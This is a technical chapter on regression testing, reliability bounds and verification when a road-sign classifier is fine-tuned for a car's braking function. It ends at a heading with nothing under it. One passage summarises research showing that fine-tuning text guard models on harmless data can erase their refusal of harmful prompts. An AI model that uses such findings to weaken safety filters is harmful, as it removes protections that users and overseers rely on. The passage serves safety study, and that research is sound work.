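After fine-tuning, the classifier still labels some images correctly but comes close to getting them wrong. Ricci and colleagues measure this with the logit margin, the logit of the true class minus the highest logit among the other classes. If the margin on a stop sign has fallen from 3 to 0.2, slightly worse light could change the answer. Listing the images whose margins fell most can reveal damage before it appears in the error count.

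#### Reducing negative flips

One remedy is distillation, which adds a term to the loss that keeps the new model's outputs close to those of an older model. In focal distillation, the term applies mainly to images the older model classified correctly, so the new model is trained less to copy its mistakes. A carmaker can run the source model on the carmaker's own images, so it doesn't need the map-maker's training data.

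Ricci and colleagues used distillation from both the old model and a separately trained new one. During training, they also added a constant to the logits of the new classes, so the model had to learn larger margins for the old classes. They removed the constant afterwards. In a test where the old and new models had the same architecture, the combined method reduced negative flips from 9.15 to 6.09 per cent of images, and the error rate on the old classes from 28.40 to 24.68 per cent.

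*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes two other approaches. One limits the negative flip rate to zero or a small constant, although in practice training relaxes this limit into a distillation term. The other keeps the old model and chooses between its answer and the new model's for each image. This could preserve more of the old behaviour, but a carmaker would have to assure both networks and the rule that chooses between them.

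### Classes missing from the new data

A classifier fine-tuned only on the signs a team cares about may no longer recognise the others. Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues investigated the cause in *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated* (2024). They took classifiers that could already recognise all the classes, fine-tuned them on about half of those classes in a new style of image, and tested them on every class in that style. For example, they took a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs and fine-tuned it on drawings, paintings and sketches. For the Office-Home dataset, which shows household and office objects in four styles, they fine-tuned on 30 of the 65 classes.

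Fine-tuning on the drawings and sketches reduced accuracy on the absent classes from 23.8 to 3.5 per cent. To test whether the features had deteriorated, the researchers replaced the output layer with a rule that assigns each image to the class with the most similar average features. With this rule, accuracy on the absent classes rose from 32.5 per cent before fine-tuning to 50.5 per cent after it. The network had kept the features it needed and could still tell the absent classes apart when they were the only options.

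Fine-tuning mainly damaged the balance between the classes it used and the classes absent from its data. Cross-entropy pushes down the logit of every class except the true one, so each training step lowers the logits of the absent classes. Mai and colleagues found that these logits fell together, which preserved their order but left them below the logits of the classes used in fine-tuning.

Their correction adds a constant γ to the logit of every absent class before classification. They estimated γ in two ways, neither of which needs images of the absent classes. The average-gap method uses the average difference between the logits of the absent classes and those of the incorrect fine-tuning classes. For the pseudo-validation method, they divided the fine-tuning classes into two groups, treated one as absent, and searched for the γ that balances accuracy between the groups. The table gives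 accuracy in per cent.

| | Drawings and sketches: fine-tuned classes | Drawings and sketches: absent classes | Office-Home: fine-tuned classes | Office-Home: absent classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 23.5 | 23.8 | 61.8 | 65.5 |
| Fine-tuned | 81.3 | 3.5 | 88.3 | 22.4 |
| Corrected, average gap | 80.3 | 30.5 | 87.7 | 44.9 |
| Corrected, pseudo-validation | 60.1 | 54.0 | 82.3 | 63.1 |
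| Fine-tuned on all classes | 72.4 | 69.8 | 81.2 | 82.9 |

The correction recovers much of the lost accuracy, but it can reduce accuracy on the fine-tuned classes. On a third group of datasets, pseudo-validation cut that accuracy from 86.4 to 47.1 per cent, below the source model's 59.3 per cent.

This trade-off matters for the braking function. Suppose the carmaker fine-tuned without any "no entry" signs, and the adapted model gives a "no entry" sign a logit of 6 for "stop" and 5 for "no entry". Adding γ = 2 to the "no entry" logit corrects the answer. But if a half-covered stop sign gets 5 for "stop" and 4 for "no entry", the same change makes the car miss the stop sign. The team should therefore choose γ using the severity matrix and test it against the limits for dangerous errors.

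Training on every class is still safer, and it gave the best accuracy on absent classes in the table. If that is impossible, the choice of optimiser matters. Mai and colleagues found that plain stochastic gradient descent preserved the absent classes over a wide range of settings, while adaptive optimisers such as Adam did so only with small enough learning rates and weight decay. Fine-tuning also helped the absent classes less when the fine-tuning classes were few or closely related. Training on dogs, for instance, helped less with trucks and televisions.

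Comparing two measures of accuracy on the absent classes helps to diagnose the problem. In the first, the classifier may give any answer, and in the second, it may choose only among those classes. If only the first has fallen, the logits have shifted, and adding a constant to correct them may help. If both have fallen, the network has lost information it needs, and adding a constant cannot restore it.

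### Probabilities and the thresholds that depend on them

Mai and colleagues use "calibration" to mean restoring the balance between groups of logits. Calibration in the usual sense, which concerns the model's predicted probabilities, needs a separate check. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes fine-tuning several pre-trained networks for microscope images of tissue. Fine-tuning consistently improved robustness and improved performance on most tasks, but it worsened calibration for several of the networks.

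Worse calibration can change what the car does even if the classifier's top answer stays the same for every image. In the earlier stop sign example, the logits were 5 for "priority road" and 2 for "stop", and a temperature of 2 raised the probability of "stop" to 0.18, which made the car brake. If fine-tuning doubles all the logits, accuracy is unchanged, but with the old temperature the probability of "stop" falls back to 0.05 and the car no longer brakes.

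The team should therefore refit the temperature on separate images before applying any cost rule or reject threshold. Monitoring networks and second-stage correctors trained on the source model's outputs also need retraining, because the adapted model produces different outputs.

### Distorted features and unfamiliar conditions

Fine-tuning can also damage performance on kinds of images missing from the new data. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) used ten pairs of datasets to compare training all the layers with training only the head. On images like those used for fine-tuning, full training averaged 85 per cent accuracy and head-only training 83 per cent. On images from a different source, full training averaged 59 per cent and head-only training 66 per cent.

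They explain that training changes the features of familiar images more than those of unfamiliar ones, and that the head then adapts to the changed features. A very small model with two input numbers, x₁ and x₂, shows how this happens. It computes one feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, which the head multiplies by v. Suppose the correct output is 2x₁ + 2x₂, pre-training has set b₁ = b₂ = 1, and the new head starts at v = 1. In all the new training examples, x₂ is 0, much as a feature of night-time images might be absent from daytime ones.

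Training only the head gives v = 2, and the output is correct for every input. Training everything in small steps raises v and b₁ together until each is about 1.41 and their product is 2. But b₂ stays at 1, because x₂ is always 0 in the training data, which makes the gradient for b₂ zero. The final output, 2x₁ + 1.41x₂, is correct on the training data, but the coefficient of x₂ is 29 per cent too small. No test with x₂ = 0 would reveal this error. For the same reason, a carmaker that fine-tunes on daytime images can't use daytime tests to rule out damage at night.

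The damage depends on the data and the purpose of the fine-tuning. *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026) found that fine-tuning on only two ultrasound images nearly doubled the rate of gross measurement failures. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) found that fine-tuning for robustness to differences between medical centres raised the robustness score of every network tested, in one case from 0.47 to 0.81, and also improved their overall performance.

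#### Training the head first

Kumar and colleagues proposed training the head first and then the whole network. In the small model, the first stage sets v to 2, which leaves no error for the second stage to correct, so the features stay the same. In their experiments, this method was 1 percentage point more accurate than ordinary full fine-tuning on familiar images and 10 points more accurate on unfamiliar ones.

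Later results are less favourable. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) shows that in its setting, the first stage doesn't find the best head for the pre-trained features, even with unlimited data. The second stage then distorted the features about as much as full fine-tuning did. The paper studies a different method, which uses smaller learning rates for the inner layers than for the outer ones.

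*Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested the head-first method on TransFuser, a driving model trained in simulation and fine-tuned on real images. With a small amount of new data, ordinary fine-tuning made the model's output more sensitive to changes in the image. Training the head first made it even more sensitive, with a response to darkening 1.96 times as large as after ordinary fine-tuning and a response to image compression 1.60 times as large. Results were similar in all four cities tested. TransFuser plans a path and does not classify signs, so these ratios may not apply to a sign classifier, but they are a good reason to test the method before relying on it.

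The same study shows that low sensitivity can be misleading. Fine-tuning made a second driving model, ReCogDrive, less sensitive to every change in the image, partly because it relied less on the image. If a sign classifier also receives the speed limit from the map, its team should check that it still responds to the sign when the two disagree.

#### Averaging the weights

Another remedy averages the weights of the source model, θ₀, with those of the fine-tuned model, θ₁:

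θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

Setting α = 0 gives the source model, and α = 1 gives the fine-tuned one. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, recommend 0.5 when developers have no better information. On six further pairs of familiar and shifted data, that value raised accuracy on the shifted images by 1.7 to 23.2 percentage points compared with ordinary fine-tuning, and lowered accuracy on the familiar images by at most 0.3 points. The averaged model is a single network, so it takes no longer to run than the fine-tuned one.

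In *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) compared several remedies on eight sets of unusual images, including sketches, cartoons and corrupted photographs. They fine-tuned a vision transformer on one set, measured the change in accuracy on the other seven, and repeated this for each set.

| Method | Average change over all eight sets (points) | Change after fine-tuning on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs (points) |
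|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | +1.3 | −4.0 |
| Head only | +0.7 | −0.1 |
| Head first, then all layers | +2.3 | −0.9 |
| Average of source and fine-tuned weights | +3.6 | +0.7 |
| Average of the source and three fine-tuned models | +3.9 | +0.7 |

Ordinary fine-tuning helped on average but did considerable harm in one case, which an average over all conditions would not show. The source model also made a large difference. Models pre-trained on LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned web images, were among the most robust before fine-tuning, but they lost so much robustness when fine-tuned on small datasets that they ended up less robust than models with less pre-training. Training only the head worked best for the LAION-2B models.

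*Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that weight averaging still helped a little when added to a newer fine-tuning method. Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 63.5 per cent on shifted images, and from 63.7 to 64.6 per cent on other tasks without further training. In *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling*, Aminbeidokhti, Medeiros and colleagues (2025) studied a related method that repeatedly resets some weights to their original values during training. They argue that such a fixed reference helps if the source model already suits the task, but limits the network's performance if it does not, as with pictures from wildlife cameras.

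Averaging moves the weights back towards the source model, so it could also bring back some of the dangerous errors that fine-tuning removed. The carmaker should therefore choose α by counting dangerous errors on validation images that include night, snow and other difficult conditions. Wortsman and colleagues found that accuracy on the target data alone was not enough to identify the most robust settings. Averaging the whole network requires both models to have the same output layer, so it is easier if the carmaker has kept the map-maker's original classes.

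### Differences between training runs

Two fine-tuning runs on the same data can produce models that make different errors, because training uses random numbers for things such as the order of the images. The seed is the number used to start generating those random numbers.

In August 2026, Sandoval and Topcu fine-tuned Llama-Guard-3, a classifier that marks text as safe or unsafe, five times on the same 480 examples, changing only the random seed. On 2,820 test items, every run reduced the errors it was meant to fix, raising the share of unsafe text caught from 76.4 per cent to between 80.3 and 85.2 per cent. But the false-alarm rate also rose, from 4.67 per cent to between 6.54 and 8.46 per cent, and four of the five models exceeded the ceiling of 6.92 per cent.

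Four of the five models passed a smaller test of 300 items, including at least three that failed the larger one. When the researchers added their correction layer and refitted it to each fine-tuned model, all five met the standard on the larger test. The original classifier also met it with its own refitted layer, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not show that the fine-tuning was needed.

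They also tested 1,290 older items not used in the fine-tuning. Depending on the seed, 4 to 8 items went from correctly to incorrectly classified, and 3 to 8 went the other way. The net change was never more than 4 items, so most of the flips would not have shown up in overall accuracy.

A carmaker should report the worst result across fine-tuning runs with different random seeds, as well as the average. If only one run in five meets the limits, the procedure is unreliable, even if that run produced an acceptable model. The team should use validation images to choose the model for release, because choosing it by its test score would make that score overstate the model's performance.

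### How far the results for text guard models apply

Hossain, Puppala and colleagues reported a much more severe failure in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, presented at a 2026 AAAI symposium. They fine-tuned three guard models, which screen text for harmful requests, on 2,000 harmless examples of instructions and answers. One of them, Granite Guardian, refused 85 per cent of harmful prompts before the fine-tuning and none after it. Its average internal representations of harmful and harmless prompts had become almost identical.

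The test used only 20 harmful prompts, and Granite Guardian's refusals fell from 17 to 0 after fine-tuning. The researchers scored answers by looking for keywords, and all 20 of the fine-tuned model's answers counted as ambiguous, neither refusing nor complying. WildGuard's refusals fell from 7 to 1, while LlamaGuard-3's rose from 1 to 3. A training penalty on changes to the features that separate harmful from harmless prompts brought Granite Guardian back to 15 refusals.

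The experiment shows that harmless training data can damage a safety function, but its numbers should not be applied to image classifiers. The guard models produce text, and the new examples trained them to follow instructions instead of screening requests. A sign classifier with a fixed output layer always returns one of its classes, and a carmaker would normally fine-tune it on more labelled signs. The fall from 23.8 to 3.5 per cent on absent classes is a closer comparison. A collapse like Granite Guardian's would be more plausible if several functions shared lower layers. For example, fine-tuning those layers to detect lane markings could change the features that an unchanged sign-reading head depends on.

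Sandoval and Topcu's results are closer to the carmaker's situation because their classifier kept the same task and the same two classes. But the variation between seeds depends on the model, the data and the training settings, so the carmaker has to measure it for its own classifier.

### A minimum regression check

The team should save the source model's output for every test image before fine-tuning, then make at least the following comparisons. It should repeat the comparisons whenever it changes the weights, including by averaging them.

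| Check | Comparison | What needs investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Individual images | Dangerous errors corrected, newly introduced and unchanged, with an exact McNemar test | Every new dangerous error, even if the total falls |
| Near misses | Logit margins on images of safety-relevant signs | Large falls in margin, especially if they share a condition |
| All classes | The full confusion matrix, including classes absent from the new data | Any dangerous confusion above its limit, or a drop in an absent class |
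| Cause of lost classes | Accuracy on absent classes with all answers allowed, and with only those classes allowed | A fall in the first figure suggests shifted logits; a fall in both suggests lost information |
| Unfamiliar conditions | Results for each kind of light, weather, camera and image quality in the input domain | A decline in any condition, even if the average improves |
| Use of the image | Responses when the image and any other input disagree | Lower sensitivity because the model relies less on the image |
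| Probabilities | Calibration overall and for the dangerous classes | Any old temperature, threshold, monitor or corrector still in use |
| Repeated training | The checks above for several seeds | Any run that exceeds a limit, or new errors that recur across runs |

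## Testing how often the adapted model fails

Comparing the adapted model with the source model image by image shows which one makes fewer dangerous errors, but the better model may still fail more often than the limits from the hazard analysis allow. To check a limit, the team has to estimate how often the adapted model will fail on untested signs. A test can give an upper bound on that rate if the test signs resemble those on the road, the labels are correct and the cases are independent. The bound is often much higher than the test error rate.

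### The bound from a test without failures

Suppose the classifier misses a stop sign with probability p. The probability that it reads n independent stop signs correctly is (1 − p)ⁿ. If this is at most 0.05, a classifier with that miss rate would get through the test without a failure no more than one time in 20. A clean result therefore rules out p, and every higher rate, with 95 per cent confidence. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05 for n gives

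n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

To rule out a miss rate of 0.001, the team needs to test 2,995 stop signs without a miss, and for 0.0001 it needs 29,956. The carmaker's limit of 0.5 per cent needs only 598. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) shows that going from 95 to 99.99 per cent confidence raises the factor of 3 to about 9, so the test needs only about three times as many signs.

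A test can also allow a few failures. With up to k failures, the condition becomes

Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ C(n, j) · pʲ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ ≤ 0.05

where the left side is the probability of seeing k or fewer failures if the true rate is p.

| Rate to rule out | Cases needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 598 | about 950 | about 1,260 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 6,290 |
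| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 47,400 | about 63,000 |

Model B, from the earlier comparison of fine-tuned models, missed 4 of 1,000 stop signs. This miss rate of 0.4 per cent is within the limit, but the upper bound on the model's true miss rate is 0.91 per cent, so the test does not show that the model meets the limit. To show that, the carmaker would need to test the model on about 1,830 stop signs with no more than four misses in total.

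A very small test can also reject a good model. A classifier with a true miss rate of 0.1 per cent, a fifth of the limit, has only a 55 per cent chance of reading all 598 signs correctly. If the team tests about 1,260 signs and allows two misses, the chance of passing rises to 87 per cent. The team has to choose the number of signs and permitted misses beforehand, because adding signs until the result looks good invalidates the bound.

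### From failures per hour to errors per image

For a function that acts often or continuously, SIL 2 requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. A classifier that processes ten images a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour. If every wrong answer were a dangerous failure, its error rate would have to be below 10⁻⁶ / 36,000, or about 2.8 errors per 100 billion decisions.

Showing this directly would require the classifier to process 108 billion independent images without an error. One car would need 342 years of continuous driving to collect them. A large fleet could collect them faster, but somebody would also have to establish the correct answer for each image, which would take about 3,400 years of uninterrupted work at one second per image. Fine-tuning the classifier again would restart the count.

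The numbers are even larger for a whole automated car. Gottschalk and colleagues used German road deaths in 2019 to estimate how many labelled images it would take to show that a car's perception is safer than a human driver. Their most favourable assumptions gave 1.5 trillion images and a labelling cost of €1.16 trillion, about a third of Germany's annual economic output. Several of their inputs are rough guesses, such as how much safer than people the public would expect the car to be, but even large changes to them would leave the test impractical. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, call this problem the "approval trap" and describe how BMW assessed its first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, which works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h.

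#### What the rest of the system changes

Most errors on single images do not cause a dangerous failure, so the classifier's own target can be much less strict. Suppose the car meets one stop sign an hour. The table shows how the requirement changes when the team counts missed signs instead of misclassified images, and then when it adds two safeguards that each catch 99 per cent of the misses.

| What counts as a dangerous failure | Highest acceptable error rate for the classifier | Failure-free cases needed |
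|---|---|---|
| Any wrong answer on any image | 2.8 in 100 billion images | 108 billion images |
| Missing a stop sign throughout the approach | 1 in 1,000,000 approaches | 3 million approaches |
| The same miss, if the driver also fails to brake | 1 in 10,000 approaches | 29,956 approaches |
| The same miss, if the driver and a map-based check both fail | 1 in 100 approaches | 299 approaches |

The last two rows are valid only if the safeguards fail independently of the classifier. In the table, the classifier also gets the braking function's whole failure allowance, although the camera, computer and brakes need a share. Gottschalk and colleagues allot perception between a tenth and a half of the total risk.

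False stops need a separate calculation because they can happen on any image. If the classifier wrongly reports "stop" in one image in 1,000, it does so 36 times an hour. The team could make the car wait for three successive "stop" readings before it brakes. If the errors were independent, three false readings in a row would occur about 0.00004 times an hour. But if each false reading has a 50 per cent chance of being followed by another, three in a row would occur about 9 times an hour. Waiting also delays the response to real stop signs by 0.2 seconds, and a car at 50 km/h travels nearly 3 metres in that time.

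### Images that fail together

Successive images from a moving car are nearly the same, so they do not count as independent tests. Gottschalk and colleagues assume that images taken less than one metre apart are strongly related and that images ten metres apart are only weakly related. Images of a snow-covered sign can stay related for the whole approach.

Suppose the carmaker takes 30 pictures of each of 1,000 stop signs and the classifier gets them all right. Treating the pictures as 30,000 independent cases would give an upper bound of 0.01 per cent on the failure rate. If the classifier tends to fail on pictures of the same sign together, it is safer to count 1,000 cases, which raises the bound to 0.3 per cent. Salako and Zhao (2022) account for such clusters in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* by adding a second unknown to the analysis, the probability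 that the software fails again immediately after a failure.

#### Redundant classifiers

Redundancy can greatly reduce the amount of test data needed, but only if the components fail independently. Werling and colleagues give a simplified example in which a car brakes if at least two of three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians respectively. They estimate from these counts that the combined system fails about 1.1 times in 100,000 encounters. Testing the combined system as a whole would take about 100,000 successful stops to reach the same estimate, which is 100 times as many encounters. Both figures are average estimates. A 95 per cent bound at that level would need almost three times as many stops.

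If two classifiers each fail with a small probability p and their failures have a correlation of ρ, the probability that both fail on the same image is approximately

ρp + p²

If two classifiers each fail on 1 per cent of images (p = 0.01) and their failures are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), both fail on one image in 10,000. If the correlation is 0.6, both fail on about 60 in 10,000, so the second classifier catches only about 40 per cent of the first one's errors.

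A correlation that high is realistic for networks using the same kind of input. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters and everyday objects. The correlation between their failures was 0.71 to 0.74 with shared training data and 0.57 to 0.66 with separate data. Changing the architecture or starting weights made almost no difference. These were simple networks, and a camera and a radar may well have less in common. But the researchers calculated that proving the correlation low enough takes about as many cases as testing the whole system directly, so a team can't avoid the large test by assuming independence.

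### The Bremen method for obstacle detection

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023), by Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska of the University of Bremen, works through a full example for freight trains that run without staff at up to 120 km/h. It sets a limit of one missed obstacle per 10 million hours, which corresponds to SIL 3. The system has three modules, each with a neural network and a conventional image-processing channel. A module reports an obstacle if either channel detects one, and the train brakes unless all three modules report a clear track.

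If each channel independently misses 4 per cent of obstacles, a module misses 0.04², or 0.16 per cent. The probability that all three modules miss the same obstacle is 0.0016³, or about 4 in a billion. With two obstacles or degraded images a day, the system would fail about 3.4 times in 10 billion hours, a rate almost 300 times lower than the limit. A single module would fail about 1.3 times in 10,000 hours, far above the limit.

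The result depends almost entirely on the six channels failing independently. If one obstacle in 10,000, such as a dark object at night, causes all six to fail, the system exceeds the limit by a factor of about 80. The limit allows this for fewer than one obstacle in about 830,000, and showing that directly would take 2.5 million encounters without a miss. Gleirscher and colleagues propose testing independence by comparing which pixels influenced each channel's answer, but two channels can rely on different pixels and still both fail because the image is too dark.

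#### Estimating the error rate of one network

*A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, a report by Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023), explains how to measure the 4 per cent. The simpler of its two methods runs the network on random labelled images and adds a margin to the observed error rate p̂:

upper bound = p̂ + 1/(2n) + z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

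Here, z is 3.09 for 99.9 per cent confidence. For an error rate of 4 per cent and a margin of 0.1 percentage points, the test needs 367,702 images, mainly because the margin is so narrow. If the network's observed error rate were 2 per cent, the same formula gives a little over 500 images to show that the true error rate is below 4 per cent.

Peleska and colleagues doubt that anyone can show that images chosen this way are independent and exercise all the relevant parts of the network. Their second method therefore uses the network's internal structure:

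1. The developers analyse the trained network mathematically and divide the possible images into equivalence classes. Within a class, a path of small changes connects any two images without changing the network's answer.
2. They draw random test images in batches large enough for each batch to include every known class.
3. They calculate the share of missed obstacles in each batch, and use the variation between batches to set an upper bound.
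4. If an image belongs to no known class, they add a new class, enlarge the batches and continue.
5. They simulate how common an undiscovered class could be without appearing in the test.

In a worked example, the network misclassifies 330 classes of images, half of them missed obstacles and half false alarms. The researchers use 450,000 images in five equal batches. An observed miss rate of 2 per cent gives an upper bound of about 2.1 per cent. They conclude that an undiscovered class would account for at most about one image in 100,000. The zero-failure bound supports this, since a class that common would go unseen in 450,000 independent images only about 1 per cent of the time.

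All the numbers in this example are fictitious, because no public collection of real obstacles on railway tracks existed at the time. The method also can't correct for unrepresentative images. If the collection contains no fallen trees, a test may cover every class found without showing how the classifier handles fallen trees. For an adapted classifier, the classes must also be recalculated after each round of fine-tuning, because they depend on the weights.

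### Covering the input domain

A random sample of road signs matches normal driving but contains few examples of rare conditions. If 0.5 per cent of signs are snow-covered, a sample of 3,300 includes about 17 of them. If the classifier reads all 17 correctly, it could still miss up to 16 per cent of snow-covered signs.

In stratified testing, the team instead divides the input domain into conditions, tests enough signs in each, and weights the results by how common each condition is on the road. In the example below, the classifier misses no stop signs. Each bound has 98.3 per cent confidence, so all three hold together with at least 95 per cent confidence.

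| Condition | Share of signs on the road | Signs tested | Upper bound on miss rate | Contribution to overall bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary light | 89.5% | 2,000 | 0.20% | 0.183% |
| Dusk | 10% | 1,000 | 0.41% | 0.041% |
| Snow | 0.5% | 300 | 1.36% | 0.007% |
| All | 100% | 3,300 | | 0.231% |

A random sample of the same size would give a lower overall bound of 0.09 per cent, but would provide little information about failures on snow-covered signs. The carmaker can also use the stratified results to recalculate the bound for other regions. If 20 per cent of signs were snow-covered and 70 per cent were in ordinary light, the bound would be 0.46 per cent, still within the limit.

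The number of cases to test grows quickly when conditions are combined. The airports, weather conditions and times of day in the airport-sign dataset of Dmitriev and colleagues make 48 combinations. Ruling out a 1 per cent error rate would take 299 signs for each combination, or 14,352 in total. Teams therefore have to decide which combinations matter most, based on the hazard analysis and the errors they have already found.

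In September 2022, the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, issued guidance on software that marks possible abnormalities in radiology images. It recommends reporting results separately for factors such as lesion size and type. Manufacturers may add difficult cases to the test set, but should not choose them based on how the software performs on them. The FDA suggests reporting results both for this set and for consecutive patients, who better represent clinical practice. A carmaker could similarly report results for its difficult road signs and for every road sign along randomly chosen routes.

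#### Synthetic images

Computer-generated images can fill gaps in the data, and Peleska and colleagues expect railway developers to need many of them. The FDA accepts simulated data for testing how well results carry over to other imaging equipment, if the manufacturer has shown the data to be valid. The carmaker could check artificial snow by comparing the classifier's errors on real and artificial snow-covered signs. If the classifier misses 2 per cent of the real signs but only 0.5 per cent of the artificial ones, the artificial images are too easy to support a bound on the failure rate, though they may still help engineers find weaknesses. Also, 10,000 artificial pictures made from 50 real signs are not 10,000 independent cases.

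#### Wrong labels and incomplete records

Wrong labels can hide the errors that matter most. Suppose a test set contains 3,000 stop signs, and annotators overlook 6 half-hidden ones and label them "other". If the classifier makes the same mistake, the test records no misses and gives an upper bound of about 0.1 per cent on the miss rate, although the classifier missed 0.2 per cent of the signs. A second, independent label for each image helps most if neither annotator can see the classifier's answers.

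Driving records are even harder to label. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) point out that when a car brakes, a safe outcome does not show that braking was necessary. Someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without braking, and the answer depends on the simulation. They also found that if a log records errors without distinguishing missed hazards from false alarms, the resulting safety claim can be dangerously optimistic, even when the assessor tries to be cautious.

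The miss rate also depends on how many decisions involved a real hazard. In an example from Salako and Muhammad, a monitor makes 50,000 decisions and misses two hazards. If only 500 of those decisions involved a real hazard, the two misses are 0.004 per cent of all decisions but 0.4 per cent of the hazards.

### Reusing a test set

A test set gradually loses its value if the team keeps using it to guide fine-tuning. Even if none of its images enter the training data, the team can adapt a model to the test by keeping only the changes that improve the score.

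When several models are tested, one can pass by luck alone. If 20 models all have error rates exactly at the limit, each has a 5 per cent chance of passing a fresh test. If each has its own test set, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one passes. The simplest correction is to divide the 5 per cent by the number of attempts. For 20 attempts and a limit of 0.1 per cent, this raises the number of failure-free cases required from 2,995 to 5,989.

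This correction is valid only if it covers every model the team might have tested. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) describes the possible sequences as a tree. Suppose the team learns only whether each model passed, and chooses its next change accordingly. There is one possible first model, two possible second models and four possible third models, so three rounds need a correction for seven models. Detailed scores would create many more branches, which is a good reason to tell developers only whether the model passed. The paper develops less conservative corrections for small test sets, such as those common in medicine.

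The FDA discourages repeated use of test data and prefers newly acquired cases. For manufacturers that want to reuse data anyway, it recommends these controls:

- selecting the test cases at random from a larger database that keeps growing
- retiring images from outdated equipment or procedures
- setting a small, fixed limit on how often each case may be used
- keeping algorithm developers away from the images and individual results
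- logging who used the data, under what conditions and with what summary result

The FDA also asks for separate results on reused and new cases. If a sign classifier misses 0.1 per cent of the reused stop signs but 0.6 per cent of the new ones, fine-tuning may have fitted it too closely to the reused signs. The carmaker could reserve other new signs for a final test and leave them unused until it has chosen the model for release.

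### Operating history from before the change

The map-maker's classifier may have read millions of signs before the carmaker adapted it, but *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* requires test evidence for a claim about the adapted model's reliability to come from that same version of the software. It says data from earlier versions of a learned component are probably unusable, because nobody can explain well enough how the versions differ.

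Conservative Bayesian inference is a possible middle way. Ordinary Bayesian inference starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and updates it with test results. Assessors can rarely justify a complete prior, so in the conservative version they state only what they can defend, such as being 80 per cent confident that the failure rate is below one in 10,000. They then calculate the lowest confidence in the safety claim that any prior fitting those statements would give after the test results are included.

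Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply this to an automated car that has driven safely in winter and now has to drive in summer. They assume 90 per cent confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter. After 200 summer driving scenarios without a failure, confidence that the summer failure rate is below one in 1,000 scenarios is 84.4 per cent. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to about 89.9 per cent, as much as about 120 more failure-free summer scenarios would.

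Additional winter data would help less and less, because the assessors are only 90 per cent sure that the model fails no more often in summer, and winter driving can't make them surer. The number of new cases that old ones can replace also depends on the chosen assumptions, so a carmaker can't count every 1,000 old cases as 120 new ones.

The car's software stays the same in this example, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates for future work. An earlier paper, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), extends the method to new versions of a vehicle by stating how the failure rates before and after the change are related. That relationship is hard to justify for a fine-tuned classifier, because fine-tuning can add errors in conditions that no comparison of the two models covered.

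The mapping record is particularly weak evidence, for the same reasons that it cannot support a proven-in-use argument. The carmaker should leave it out when calculating the bound, but can use it to choose difficult test conditions. Reusing earlier records would be easier to justify if the carmaker later fine-tuned a classifier that already controlled braking in its own cars and had well-labelled records of every approach to a stop sign. Even then, it would have to justify its level of confidence that the new version is no worse, and show how much the safety claim depends on that level.

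## Proving properties after the weights have changed

A statistical test estimates how often a classifier fails on images like those tested. Formal verification proves that a property holds for every image in a defined set, including images nobody has taken. The proof is calculated from the network's weights, so it no longer applies once fine-tuning changes them. Several methods reuse part of the old proof to reduce the computation needed for the next one, but researchers have mostly tested them on small networks.

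### Local robustness and interval bounds

The most common property in this field is local robustness, which means that small changes to an image do not change its class. For an image x₀ of class c, it requires

z_c(x) > z_j(x) for every other class j and every x with |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for all i

where z are the logits, xᵢ is the value of pixel i, and ε is the largest permitted change. With ε = 2 on a scale from 0 to 255, every pixel may become up to two levels brighter or darker, independently of the others. A carmaker could restrict j to the dangerous confusions in its severity matrix. The verifier would then have to rule out reading a stop sign as "priority road", but not as another sign that also makes the car stop.

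The simplest way to prove the property is to calculate with ranges instead of single numbers. Suppose a tiny network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden neurons:

a = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂), b = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The network answers "stop" if the margin m = 2a − b is positive. For a stop sign with x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.3, m is 0.9. If each input may change by up to 0.1, x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.4. Then a lies between 0.6 and 1.2, and b between 0.7 and 1.1, so m is at least 2 × 0.6 − 1.1 = 0.1, and the network answers "stop" for every permitted input.

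This bound is conservative because it combines the lowest a with the highest b, which no single input produces. The true minimum of m is 0.3. In a deep network, such errors accumulate from layer to layer, and the bounds can become too wide to prove the property.

### What a proof leaves open

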